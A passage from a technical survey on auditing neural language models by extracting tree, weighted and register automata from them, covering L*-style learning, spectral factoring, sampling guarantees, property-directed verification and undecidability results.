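A tree automaton avoids this growth. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, write a bracketed string as a tree in which each opening bracket has one branch for its contents and another for its closing bracket and whatever follows. The automaton computes the state of each node from the states of its branches, so it can handle brackets nested to any depth with a fixed number of states. Their method uses L*-style queries but replaces the equivalence query with a statistical test on random trees. It needs only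 yes-or-no answers from the network, so it also works on transformers.

An earlier version of this approach, designed for recurrent networks, queried the network only on well-matched strings and recorded all others as rejected. It therefore could not distinguish a network that recognises balanced brackets perfectly from one that accepts every string.

Da Silva and Yovine changed the learner so that it also queries badly matched strings. On a transformer trained on one type of bracket, the tree automaton then grew from two states to as many as 53, because the transformer accepted some strings with unmatched brackets. The grammars extracted with and without these extra queries gave the same answers on every well-matched string in a sample of 2,000 trees. An auditor who looked only at the grammar would have missed the fault. A single badly matched string that the network accepts proves the fault,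 but failing to find one is weak evidence that the network is free of it, because the learner tries only the strings that come up in building its table.

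## Weighted automata fitted to a model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. An auditor may want to know how likely a type of output is, not just whether it can occur. Running L* with a probability threshold discards the model's probabilities, but a weighted automaton can keep them. Researchers build such automata by fitting weights to states chosen in advance, by learning the states through queries, or by factoring a matrix of string probabilities.

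The methods are easy to compare on a very small model that writes only the letter a. After an even number of a's, the model stops or writes another with equal probability, and after an odd number it always writes another. It therefore never writes an odd number of a's in total, and it writes zero, two and four a's with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. A weighted automaton with two states, one for even counts and one for odd, reproduces these probabilities exactly, while an automaton with one state can only approximate them.

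### Choosing the states and fitting the weights

Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, start from a deterministic automaton without weights and find the weights that bring it closest to the model. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

where x runs over all strings, p(x) is the model's probability for x, and q(x) is the automaton's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the automaton gives probability zero to any string that the model can write.

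The probability of a string is a product of next-symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over positions. At each position, the automaton is in some state s and gives the next symbol σ the weight w(σ|s). Grouping the positions by state and symbol gives

D(p‖q) = constant − Σₛ Σ_σ c(σ, s) · log w(σ|s)

The count c(σ, s) is the expected number of times, in one string from the model, that the model writes σ while the automaton is in state s. The constant depends only on the model. The weights in one state do not affect the terms for any other, so each state has its own best solution. The weights in a state must sum to one, and under that condition the sum is largest when they are proportional to the counts:

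w(σ|s) = c(σ, s) / Σ_τ c(τ, s)

In the example, an average string has two a's and one stop. The one-state automaton with the smallest divergence from the model therefore generates an a with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3. Its divergence is 0.755 bits. It gives the empty string a probability of 1/3 instead of the model's 1/2, and it gives a probability of 2/9 to the string "a", which the model never generates.

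Summing the counts over all strings is infeasible for a neural network, so Suresh and colleagues estimate them from sampled strings. At each position in a sample, their method adds the network's whole next-symbol distribution to the counts, not just the sampled symbol. A word can therefore receive weight even if it appears in none of the samples. If the automaton has failure transitions, as compact n-gram models do, the simple formula no longer applies in general. An iterative procedure then improves the weights, but it may settle on a suboptimal solution.

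The main experiment used an LSTM trained on 132 million words of English broadcast news. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. These are the results on held-out text, where each automaton has about two million n-grams and the last three rows use 32 million sampled sentences:

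| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.5 |
| Trigram model trained on the original text | 144.4 |
| Trigram model trained on the LSTM's samples | 151.8 |
| Weights fitted to the LSTM, states from the original trigram model | 140.8 |
| Weights fitted to the LSTM, states from the samples | 143.9 |

Fitting improved the trigram model slightly, but it remained far worse than the LSTM. To find out why, Suresh and colleagues fitted the same states directly to the test text and got a perplexity of 121.1, which is the lowest those states allow on that text if the procedure found the best weights. They then built a larger set of states from the trigrams of the test text, fitted it to the LSTM, and reached 81. Using the test text to choose the states makes that figure optimistic, but it indicates that most of the loss comes from the choice of states and not from the weights.

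For the divergence to be finite, the fitted automaton must accept every string the model can generate, so it is an over-approximation. A typical neural language model gives every word at least a tiny probability in every context, so the automaton has to accept every sequence of words. A reachability search would then find a path to any forbidden sequence, however unlikely the model is to generate it. A useful audit would instead compute how probable the forbidden sequences are.

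### Learning the states with a tolerance

The states can also come from the model itself. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to networks that predict the next symbol. Their observation table stores the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. Whole-string probabilities would not work because they shrink towards zero as strings grow, which would make all long strings look alike.

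A network gives a slightly different distribution after almost every prefix, so requiring exact equality would create a new state each time. The algorithm therefore treats two prefixes as equal if the corresponding probabilities in their rows all differ by at most a tolerance t, usually 0.1.

Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose t is 0.15 and three prefixes give the next symbol probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The first two prefixes are close enough to share a state, and so are the last two, but the first and last are not. The middle prefix could be grouped with either, so more than one grouping is possible, whereas in ordinary L* equal rows can be grouped in only one way. Weiss and colleagues first cluster the prefixes, then split the clusters until all members of each are close to one another and every symbol leads from a cluster to a single next cluster.

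The choice of grouping can change the number of states in the resulting automaton. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives an example with these three probabilities in which one grouping leads to two states and the other to three.

They also show that there can be a good automaton that no learner of this kind finds. Their example is again a model that writes only a's. It continues with probability 0.4 when the number of a's so far is in the list 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, where the gaps keep growing, and with probability 0.6 otherwise. An automaton with a single state that always continues with probability 0.5 is within 0.15 of the model everywhere. But the prefixes with 3 and 6 a's can't share a state in the learner's automaton, because adding three more a's takes the first to 6, where the probability is 0.4, and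 the second to 9, where it is 0.6. Every pair of numbers in the list can be separated this way by adding some number of a's, so the learner needs infinitely many states.

Replacing the tolerance with fixed intervals makes the grouping unique. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, divide the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treat two probabilities as equal if they fall in the same one. This relation is transitive, and probabilities it treats as equal differ by at most 1/κ, but it separates close values such as 0.499 and 0.501 when a boundary lies between them. Carrasco and colleagues prove that an L*-style learner then finds the smallest suitable automaton whenever a finite one exists, provided it gets correct answers to its equivalence queries.

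The growing gaps are still a problem with intervals, however. With three intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 both lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so one state is enough, but this only guarantees errors of at most 1/3. Guaranteeing errors below 0.15 takes at least seven intervals, which separate 0.4 from 0.6, so the learner again needs infinitely many states.

### How closely the learned automata match

Weiss and colleagues tested their learner on LSTMs, comparing it with n-gram models built from the LSTMs' own samples. They replaced each equivalence query with 500 samples. Agreement here is the share of positions at which the automaton and the LSTM have the same most likely next symbol. The numbered sets come from a public sequence prediction competition. Their n-gram models used five million samples each, and those for the cycle of nine states used 500,000:

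| LSTM trained on | Symbols | Agreement of learned automaton | States | Agreement of n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cycle of nine states | 2 | 100% | 9 | 87.1% |
| Set 0 | 4 | 91.6% | 4,988 | 90.4% |
| Set 2 | 10 | 92.0% | 962 | 72.2% |
| Set 4 | 33 | 69.9% | 4,999 | 90.1% |
| Set 6 | 60 | 40.7% | 5,000 | 71.5% |

The learner recovered the exact structure of small automata, including ones that must keep track of information from arbitrarily far back, which no n-gram model can do. The n-gram models did better on six of the ten competition sets, including those with natural language, but they were also much larger. The one for set 4 had 186,601 table entries, while the learner could store at most 5,000 prefixes.

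On another set, the learner accepted a single-state automaton that agreed with the LSTM at 62.4% of positions. With the tolerance halved to 0.05 and the cut-offs for improbable prefixes and suffixes switched off, it produced an automaton with 152 states and 90.7% agreement. The first automaton had passed the sampling test, so passing that test is weak evidence of agreement when the tolerance is too loose for the model.

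### GPT-2 under a guiding automaton

A large language model has too many tokens for this kind of learning, but restricting its output can make it feasible. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, combined GPT-2, an early large language model, with a guiding automaton that lists the symbols allowed at each step. A sampling rule then keeps the two most probable of these and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The learner builds an automaton for the combined system and skips continuations with probability zero. On randomly generated automata with 1,000 states, skipping them made the learner about 24 times as fast as the standard version.

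One test examined gender bias. The guiding automaton allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields of study. GPT-2 does not read words directly. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, and one of its settings determines whether a word starts with a space. With the space, "medicine" is a single token. Without it, the word becomes "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of three predictions. The two settings gave these results:

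| Sentence | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Engineering appears only for the man with the space and only for the woman without it. The setting with the space matches ordinary English, while the other seems to join "in" directly to the next word. An auditor who examined only the automaton could not tell which setting had produced it. The automaton also doesn't show how close a third-place field was to the second, because the sampling rule gives third place probability zero even when the gap is very small.

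The sampling rule can also prevent strings from ending. In a small example by Carrasco and colleagues, stopping is the third most likely option in one state, so keeping only the top two removes it. Strings that start with b, which account for 70% of the probability, then never end.

In a second test, the researchers drew 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from GPT-2 and another 10,000 from a learned automaton. When the guide allowed only single digits, standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the samples, which is consistent with a close match but does not prove one. When the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, a coarse test with ten bins again found no significant difference, but a test with 20 bins found a clear one. The researchers could only compare samples for GPT-2, whereas they could check equivalence exactly for automata they had generated themselves.

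### Factoring a matrix of string probabilities

The Hankel matrix of a model has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and the entry for p and s is the probability of the string ps. For the model that writes an even number of a's, the matrix begins like this:

| | empty | a | aa | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **aa** | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
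| **aaa** | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 |

The third row is half the first, and the fourth is half the second. Every later row is also a multiple of one of the first two, so the matrix has rank 2. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that the rank of the Hankel matrix equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for the function, and that no such automaton exists if the rank is infinite.

In an automaton with n states, the weight of ps is a sum over the states that the automaton can be in after p. Each term multiplies the weight of reaching the state by the weight of finishing s from there. The matrix is therefore the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n, which proves one half of the theorem. The proof of the other half turns a factorisation of the matrix into an automaton.

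The weights may be negative. *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* gives the example of the function that maps a string of j a's to 2ʲ − 1.

Its first three rows begin 0, 1, 3; 1, 3, 7; and 3, 7, 15. The third row is three times the second minus twice the first, so two states are enough. The L*-style learner in *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) adds a state only when a new row is not a linear combination of the rows it already has.

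The spectral method finds the factors by singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple matrices of rank 1, each with a number, its singular value, that measures its size. Keeping only the r largest gives the closest matrix of rank r, written UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. For each symbol σ, the method also builds a matrix H_σ whose entries are the probabilities of pσs, and computes the transition weights as

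M_σ = Σ^(−1/2) · Uᵀ · H_σ · V · Σ^(−1/2)

The example needs only the first two rows and columns. They contain 1/2 and 1/4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the singular values are 1/2 and 1/4. The matrix H_a has 1/4 in both off-diagonal entries. The formula gives an automaton with two states, in which each a moves to the other state with weight 0.707. The starting and stopping weights are both 0.707 for the first state and 0 for the second. The string aa gets 0.707⁴, which is 1/4, and every string of odd length gets 0, so the automaton is exact.

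Keeping only the larger singular value leaves one state, and the weight for reading "a" becomes zero. The automaton gives the empty string its correct probability of 1/2 and every other string zero, even with more rows and columns. The one-state automaton fitted by divergence made the opposite error by allowing strings that the model never generates.

Truncation can produce negative "probabilities" or a total other than one. Weiss and colleagues compared their learner with the spectral method, which had higher agreement on only two of the ten competition sets. Its agreement was 94.7% on set 0, 54.7% on set 4 and 29.5% on set 6. They used at most 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes because the full matrix is infinite.

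### A proposed route from transformers

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026) propose applying the spectral method to transformers. Their method rewrites a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, then factors that network's Hankel matrix. They also describe a test of whether a model's output follows the distribution of a known automaton. They have not run the method or the test on a real transformer, and several steps need fixing.

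The recurrent network processes the tokens in order and keeps a running average of their values, weighted by attention. The attention scores depend on the query, a vector that the transformer computes from the last token. The network therefore needs the last token before it can process the first, and its output is correct only at the last position. The probability of a whole string, however, is a product of predictions at every position, each with its own query.

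In the simplified transformer, the query depends only on the current token, so a recurrent network could keep a separate running average for each token in the vocabulary, or 50,000 averages for 50,000 tokens. This method would not work for deeper transformers, where the query in later layers depends on the whole preceding text.

The output formula also wrongly divides by the total weight, although the update rule already keeps a normalised average. For two tokens with scores of zero and values of 1 and 3, the update rule gives the correct average of 2, but the extra division turns it into 1. Neither problem affects the spectral step, which needs only the probabilities of strings. The transformer can supply these directly, so the recurrent network is unnecessary.

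The size of the matrix is a more serious obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues use every string up to a length θ as both a prefix and a suffix. With two symbols and θ = 10, the matrix has 2,047 rows and 4.2 million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has 2.5 billion rows and about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. They acknowledge this exponential growth and suggest sampling. Their error bound leaves out the smallest singular value that the method keeps. The formula for the transition weights divides by this value, so a very small one can greatly magnify errors.

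### The distribution test

The proposed test compares samples from an unknown distribution P with a known distribution Q. It should accept if the distance ‖P − Q‖₁ = Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)| is below ε and reject if it is above ε. No fixed number of samples is enough for this, because distributions at distances just below and just above ε produce almost the same samples. A workable test needs a gap between the distance below which it must accept and the distance above which it must reject.

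The algorithm divides the strings into a head, containing those up to length θ, and a tail, containing all longer ones. It rejects if too many samples fall in the tail. Otherwise it runs an existing test on the head. This test reliably accepts distances below ε/3 and rejects those above ε, but may do either in between.

The proof relies on the head distance being below ε/3 whenever the total distance is below ε and the tail contributes at most 2ε/3. This does not follow, because the tail may contribute much less than 2ε/3. For example, if ε = 0.3 and two distributions differ by 0.27, entirely on short strings, the test should accept. But the head distance is then 0.27, which is above ε/3 = 0.1, so the test may reject. The argument for rejection has a similar gap. With the same ε, if the head contributes 0.15 and the tail 0.16, the total is 0.31 and the test should reject, but it may accept.

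Counting all strings longer than θ as a single outcome would repair the argument. If their total probability under Q is below ε/3, merging them lowers the distance by less than 2ε/3. The test would then reliably accept when the total distance is below ε/3 and reject when it is above 5ε/3.

The formula for θ also needs correcting. For a one-state automaton that continues with probability 0.9, it gives θ = 1 when the tail's probability is required to be below 0.1. But 81% of strings are longer than one symbol, and θ has to be at least 21. With a two-symbol alphabet, the head then contains about 4.2 million strings, and the number of samples the test needs grows almost in proportion to the number of strings.

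### What a program can compute about a weighted automaton

A program can answer some questions about weighted automata exactly. For example, it can decide in polynomial time whether two automata give every string the same weight. For each prefix, the program computes one vector per automaton, with a weight for every state, and joins the two. It searches prefixes in order of length and keeps only those whose joined vector is not a linear combination of earlier ones. If the automata have m and n states, the joined vectors have m + n entries, so the program keeps at most m + n prefixes. If the automata give each of these prefixes the same weight, they agree on every string.

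Two automata can assign the same probability to every finite string and still make different next-symbol predictions. Mayr and colleagues give an example, which is possible because more than 99% of the probability in each automaton belongs to runs that never stop.

The program can also compute the probability of a regular event, meaning that the output belongs to the language of some finite automaton. It forms the product of the weighted automaton and a deterministic automaton for the event, then solves a system of linear equations. For example, suppose the event is an odd number of a's, and the fitted automaton is the one that writes an a with probability 2/3 and stops with probability 1/3. Let e be the probability that the final count is odd when the count so far is even, and let o be the same probability when the count so far is odd. Then e = (2/3)o and o = 1/3 + (2/3)e, so e = 2/5. Since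 the count starts at zero, this is the automaton's exact probability for the event, but the model's own probability is zero.

Suresh and colleagues use the same kind of product to restrict a general language model to the phrases a person might use to set an alarm. They then divide each phrase's probability by the total for all those phrases to get its relative frequency.

Finding the most probable string is easy for a deterministic automaton. Each string has only one path, so the task becomes a shortest-path search with the negative logarithm of each probability as the edge length. In a nondeterministic automaton, one string may have a single path with probability 0.4 while another has two paths with probability 0.3 each. The second string is more probable, with a total of 0.6, but the first has the most probable path. Finding the most probable string is NP-hard for nondeterministic automata,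 including HMMs.

| Question | Deterministic, with probabilities | Nondeterministic, with probabilities | Any real weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two automata give every string the same weight? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| What is the total weight of a regular event? | Linear equations | Linear equations | Linear equations, if the sum converges |
| Does any string have a weight above a given threshold? | Shortest path | NP-hard | Undecidable |

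Divergence fitting and the tolerance-based learners produce deterministic automata, for which all three questions are tractable. The spectral method generally produces automata with arbitrary real weights. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string has a weight above a given threshold, or even whether some string has a negative "probability".

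## What a verdict on the automaton proves about the model

Whether the result of a search or calculation on an automaton also holds for the model depends on the direction in which the two differ. An automaton that often differs from the model, but only in one direction (for example, only by accepting sequences the model rejects), can be used to prove more about the model than one that rarely differs from it but does so in both directions.

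### The direction of error

Consider a rule that something never happens, such as the rule that a verb tag never directly follows a determiner tag. An over-approximation allows everything the model does, and perhaps more. If it never breaks the rule, the model cannot break it either. An under-approximation allows only things the model does, so if it breaks the rule, the model does too. The opposite verdicts do not carry over:

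| Automaton | It never breaks the rule | It breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The model never does | Open until someone tests the counterexample |
| Under-approximation | Open | The model does too |
| Errs in both directions | Open | Open until someone tests the counterexample |

When a search of the automaton finds a violation, it also returns the string that causes it, and running the model on that string shows whether the violation is real. If the model handles the string correctly, the violation was a false alarm, but the model's behaviour on other strings is still unknown.

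The directions of approximation swap when a rule requires the model to accept something. To prove that a network accepts every valid date, for example, an auditor needs an under-approximation that accepts every valid date. In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) handle such rules by inverting the network's answers, which turns "must accept" into "must never reject" so that the same procedure applies.

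They also give an example of a rule that is simpler than the task. A finite automaton can't recognise valid XML documents, because tags can nest to any depth, but it can express the weaker rule that every opening tag has a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it. The check only has to show that every document the network accepts satisfies this rule.

An over-approximation can be too loose to prove anything. For example, the weighted automata that Suresh and colleagues fitted to a language model usually accept every sequence of words, so they violate every rule that forbids any sequence.

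### What carries over from the compiled taggers

Kempe's b-type transducers with both look-back and look-ahead are over-approximations of the HMM, because their outputs always include the HMM's answer. On "The poor need the money", the transducer with a window of (1,1) gives two taggings, the HMM's DET NOUN VERB DET NOUN and also DET ADJ NOUN DET NOUN. Both obey the rule that a verb never directly follows an adjective. If a search finds no violation on any other input, the HMM obeys this rule everywhere. If the rule instead forbids the sequence ADJ NOUN DET, the search finds the second tagging, and running the HMM on the same classes shows that this is a false alarm.

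The search must cover all of the machine's outputs, because the one Kempe's tagger keeps may differ from the HMM's. If the search finds no violation in the full set, neither the HMM nor the tagger can produce one, since both always pick from that set. The proof also assumes that taggings never tie in probability, or that the construction and the HMM break ties in the same way.

A b-type machine that looks in only one direction, such as the greedy n1 machine, gives no such guarantee. A rule can hold for the machine and fail for the HMM, or the reverse.

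Before Kempe fills its gaps, the s-type transducer tags every sentence it accepts exactly as the HMM does. Any violation in its output is therefore also a violation by the HMM, and if its output contains no violations, the HMM commits none on the sentences the transducer accepts. The auditor can run the transducer to see which sentences it accepts, and use the HMM for the rest.

The completed version, s+n1, is not guaranteed to match the HMM on the filled-in stretches. From this version alone, an auditor cannot tell which parts of a clean result apply to the HMM. If the auditor has kept the uncompleted transducer, they can use it to restrict the search to sentences made of stored stretches.

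A machine's rate of agreement with the model does not determine whether a verdict on the machine also holds for the model. With 36 tags, the s+n1 machine built from a million words agreed with the HMM on 99.90% of the tags in Kempe's test text, differing on about 20 words. The b-type (1,1) machine agreed on 98.11%, differing on about 377 words. Yet a search that finds no violation in the b-type machine proves that the HMM obeys the rule on every input, while the same result for the s+n1 machine does not.

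### What a sampling test guarantees

An automaton extracted from a neural network usually accepts some strings that the network rejects and rejects others that the network accepts, and nobody has a list of these strings. A sampling test, which compares the automaton's answers with the network's on random strings, can put an upper bound on how common they are.

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use such a test for each of L*'s equivalence queries. If two machines differ on a share ε of strings or more, the probability that m independent samples reveal no difference is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). To keep this below a chosen error probability δ, the test needs at least (1/ε) · log(1/δ) samples, where log is the natural logarithm. L* may need several tests, and each gives a wrong automaton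 another chance to pass, so the sample for the ith test is larger:

mᵢ = (i/ε) · log(2/δ), rounded up

With this formula, the probability of wrongly passing the ith test is at most (δ/2)ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to less than δ however many tests L* runs. For ε = δ = 0.005, the first test uses 1,199 strings and the second 2,397. If the final automaton passes and never breaks the rule, the auditor can conclude with 99.5% confidence that the network breaks it on at most 0.5% of strings.

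Lowering ε makes the test larger and extraction slower. Mayr and colleagues extracted automata from a network that had learned balanced brackets from 500,000 strings. When they lowered ε from 0.005 to 0.00005, the average test grew from 1,899 strings to 203,007, and the average extraction time rose from 3.1 to 10.0 seconds.

Learning sometimes stops at a size limit while the automaton still disagrees with the network on k of the m samples. The bound on the disagreement rate is then log(C(m, k)/δ)/(m − k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from m. With 10 disagreements in 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.8%, eight times the observed rate.

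All these guarantees apply only to the distribution the samples came from. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate a string by stopping with a fixed probability p before each symbol and otherwise adding a random symbol, with all symbols equally likely by default. The average length is 1/p − 1. If p is 0.1, strings average nine symbols, and strings of 73 or more symbols have a total probability of 0.00046. A network that breaks the rule on all of these long strings could still count as approximately correct for ε = 0.0005, as could one that breaks it whenever a string contains a particular long trigger.

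Even if the strings in use follow the test distribution, a network with ε = 0.0005 that processes a million strings a day could break the rule up to 500 times a day. If users choose their strings to cause violations, the test does not bound how often they succeed.

### A swapped formula

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also use sampling without an automaton. They draw strings, run them through the network, and stop as soon as the network accepts one that the rule forbids. If n strings pass, the network counts as "ε-approximately correct", which means that strings it accepts against the rule have a total probability below ε. This definition ignores strings that the network wrongly rejects. The sample size is

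n = log(2/γ) / (2ε²)

where γ is the permitted probability of a wrong verdict. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples can be from its true value.

An earlier version of the work, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), apparently swaps the two parameters and prints log(2/ε)/(2γ²). This made no difference in its experiments, where both were 0.0005, but it can matter when they differ. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.05, the swapped formula gives only 1,981 strings. A network that breaks the rule on one string in 10,000 would then pass about 82% of the time, instead of the intended maximum of 5%.

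The corrected Hoeffding formula requires far more strings than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for estimating an unknown rate, but this test passes only if there are no violations in the sample, so a calculation based on (1 − ε)ⁿ applies. With both parameters at 0.0005, that calculation requires 15,202 strings, compared with 16.6 million for the Hoeffding formula.

### Checking the rule during learning

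In what they call property-directed verification, Khmelnitsky and colleagues check every automaton that L* proposes against the rule, rather than waiting for one that passes the sampling test. If a proposal accepts a string that the rule forbids, the program runs that string through the network. If the network also accepts it, the program has found a real fault and stops. Otherwise the network and the proposal disagree, so the program returns the string to L* as a counterexample. Only a proposal that obeys the rule goes on to the sampling test.

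For multiples of three, L* first proposes the automaton that accepts every string with an even number of 1s. Suppose the rule is that the network must reject any string consisting of a 1, then an odd number of 0s, then another 1. These strings represent numbers such as 5, 17 and 65, none of which is divisible by three. The proposed automaton breaks the rule because it accepts 101. A correct network rejects 101, so the program returns the string to L*, which then finds the correct three-state automaton. A faulty network that accepts 101 breaks the rule itself, so the program can report the fault without a more accurate automaton.

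The sampling test in this method only needs to look for strings that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If these strings have a total probability below ε, the automaton is an over-approximation of the network except on that share of strings. Since the automaton obeys the rule, the network can break the rule only on those strings.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* compares three approaches on 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes each:

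| Approach | Specifications with a fault found |
|---|---|
| Sampling the network directly | 122 |
| Checking the rule during learning | 109 |
| Extracting an automaton, then checking it | 30 |

Checking during learning found faults in more than three times as many cases as checking afterwards, and it used much smaller automata, averaging 26 states instead of 319. Direct sampling, which tests random strings against the rule without an automaton, found the most faults. When it finds none, it gives the same kind of guarantee. A run that reaches the time limit before testing enough strings gives no guarantee.

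The automaton has the advantage of turning one fault into a pattern. In the example, suppose a faulty network accepts 101. Inserting 00 between the two 1s leads back to the same state of the two-state automaton and keeps the number of 0s odd. The automaton therefore predicts that the network also accepts 10001, 1000001 and so on. In general, the program looks for a point in the counterexample where the automaton and the rule can both go around a loop, then runs the longer strings through the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* reports such repeating faults for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. The pattern can help developers find the cause, although running the network can confirm only finitely many of its strings.

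Mayr and colleagues combine learning and checking by using L* to learn the set of strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids, instead of the network's language. To answer a membership query, their program runs the string through the network, checks it against the rule, and returns yes only if the string is a violation. The rule therefore does not have to be an automaton and could even be another network.

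An accepting state in the learned automaton can come only from a string for which the answer was yes, so any non-empty automaton proves that the network has a fault. Learning an automaton of the network first and checking it afterwards does not give this certainty. Mayr and colleagues show that the false alarms from such an automaton have a total probability of at most ε, but if all its violations together have a probability below ε, every one of them could be a false alarm.

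If the violations are rare, this method works much like plain sampling. L* starts by querying the empty string and each single symbol. If none is a violation, it proposes an automaton that accepts nothing, and the sampling test has to find the first violation by chance.

### A stand-in for sequences of numbers

An auditor may also want to know whether small changes to an input change the model's answer. For strings of symbols, the auditor can check this against a finite automaton too, because, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out, the strings within a fixed number of edits of a regular set also form a regular set. For sensor readings or prices, the automaton has to compare numbers, which can take infinitely many values.

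*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses register automata, which have finitely many states and a few registers for storing numbers. To check that a sequence is strictly increasing, for example, they keep the last number in a register and compare the next one with it. One automaton in the paper recognises a price trend in which each peak and each trough is higher than the one before. The rule can be fragile. In one stretch of S&P 500 prices from 2024, even a slightly lower final price would end the trend.

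Their checker decides exactly whether any sequence within a given distance of an input changes the automaton's answer. It searches for the shortest path in a graph, where a path's length is the size of the change to the input. This works because the smallest change that alters the answer can always use numbers from a finite set, or arbitrarily close to them. For a fixed number of registers, the check takes polynomial time.

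To apply this to a network, the program learns a register automaton from the network's answers and compares the two on 600 new sequences, allowing up to 30 disagreements. On every sequence where they agree, the checker looks for a nearby sequence that changes the automaton's answer. If that sequence also changes the network's answer, this proves that the network is not robust at that input. Otherwise it is a false alarm, which the program uses to improve the automaton. The program accepts the automaton only when the checker finds no such nearby sequence.

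With these settings, an accepted automaton agrees with the network on at least 90% of sequences from the test distribution, with 95% confidence. A second calculation shows, also with 95% confidence, that the automaton agrees with the network but is unstable on at most about 0.5% of sequences. Together, these bounds give 90% confidence that the automaton both agrees with the network and is stable on at least 89.5% of sequences.

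Hong and colleagues state that this theorem concerns the automaton, not the network. The network may change its answer on a nearby sequence where the automaton does not. Agreement on sequences drawn from the distribution cannot rule this out, because the nearby sequences may be very rare in that distribution.

The confidence levels also apply to a single round of testing, but the experiments allowed up to ten. Hong and colleagues show how to correct for this by adding the error probabilities of all rounds. After ten rounds, confidence in the 90% agreement figure falls from 95% to 50%. Another 461 sequences per round would restore it to 95%.

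The experiments covered 19 tasks, with two networks for each (an LSTM and a transformer) and five measures of distance, for 190 combinations. In 142 of these, the program found a change that altered the network's answer. In 38 it accepted an automaton as robust, and the other ten were inconclusive after ten rounds. The 142 negative results are certain because each includes an example confirmed on the network, but the 38 positive results are statistical and apply directly only to the automata.

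Before reaching these verdicts, the program discarded 1,837 false alarms, in which the automaton changed its answer but the network did not. Each accepted automaton agreed with its network on at least 95.2% of the test sequences, and half agreed on 99.6% or more. An auditor who checked only the automata would have reported many faults that the networks did not have.

The results depended strongly on the measure of distance. Of the 38 combinations accepted as robust, 36 used one of the two measures that add up changes to the numbers without changing the length. Another measure, dynamic time warping, treats sequences as close if one is a stretched version of the other, and all 38 combinations that used it failed. In 26 of these, stretching the sequence changed the network's answer without any change to the numbers themselves. Most methods that verify the network itself fix the input length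 in advance, so they cannot find such examples.

### Why no general equivalence check exists

An auditor would not need sampling if a program could decide whether a network and an automaton agree on every string. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved that no program can decide whether two recurrent networks agree on every string for all pairs of networks, even those with a single layer. The networks in the proof have fractions as weights, use exact arithmetic and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and predict the next symbol with a softmax.

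The proof uses the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it ever stops. Chen and colleagues build a network that carries out one step of a given program for each symbol a it reads. While the program is running, the network gives equal probability to another a and to the end of the string. If the program stops, the network briefly gives the end of the string a probability of 0.73. The network therefore matches a second network, which always gives each option a probability of one half, if and only if the program never stops. A method that could always tell whether two such networks match would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

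A weighted automaton with one state can replace the trivial network, so deciding whether a network equals an automaton is also impossible in general. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove this directly in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. It follows that no program can compute the distance between a network and an automaton in every case, whatever the measure, because a distance of zero means that they are equal. Checking the network without an automaton does not avoid the problem, since Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that no program can always decide whether a network gives at least one string in a given regular set a probability above some threshold.

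These proofs require unlimited precision, because the network stores the program's memory in the digits of its hidden numbers. A comparison is possible in principle for a network on a real computer, but it is usually far too large to carry out.

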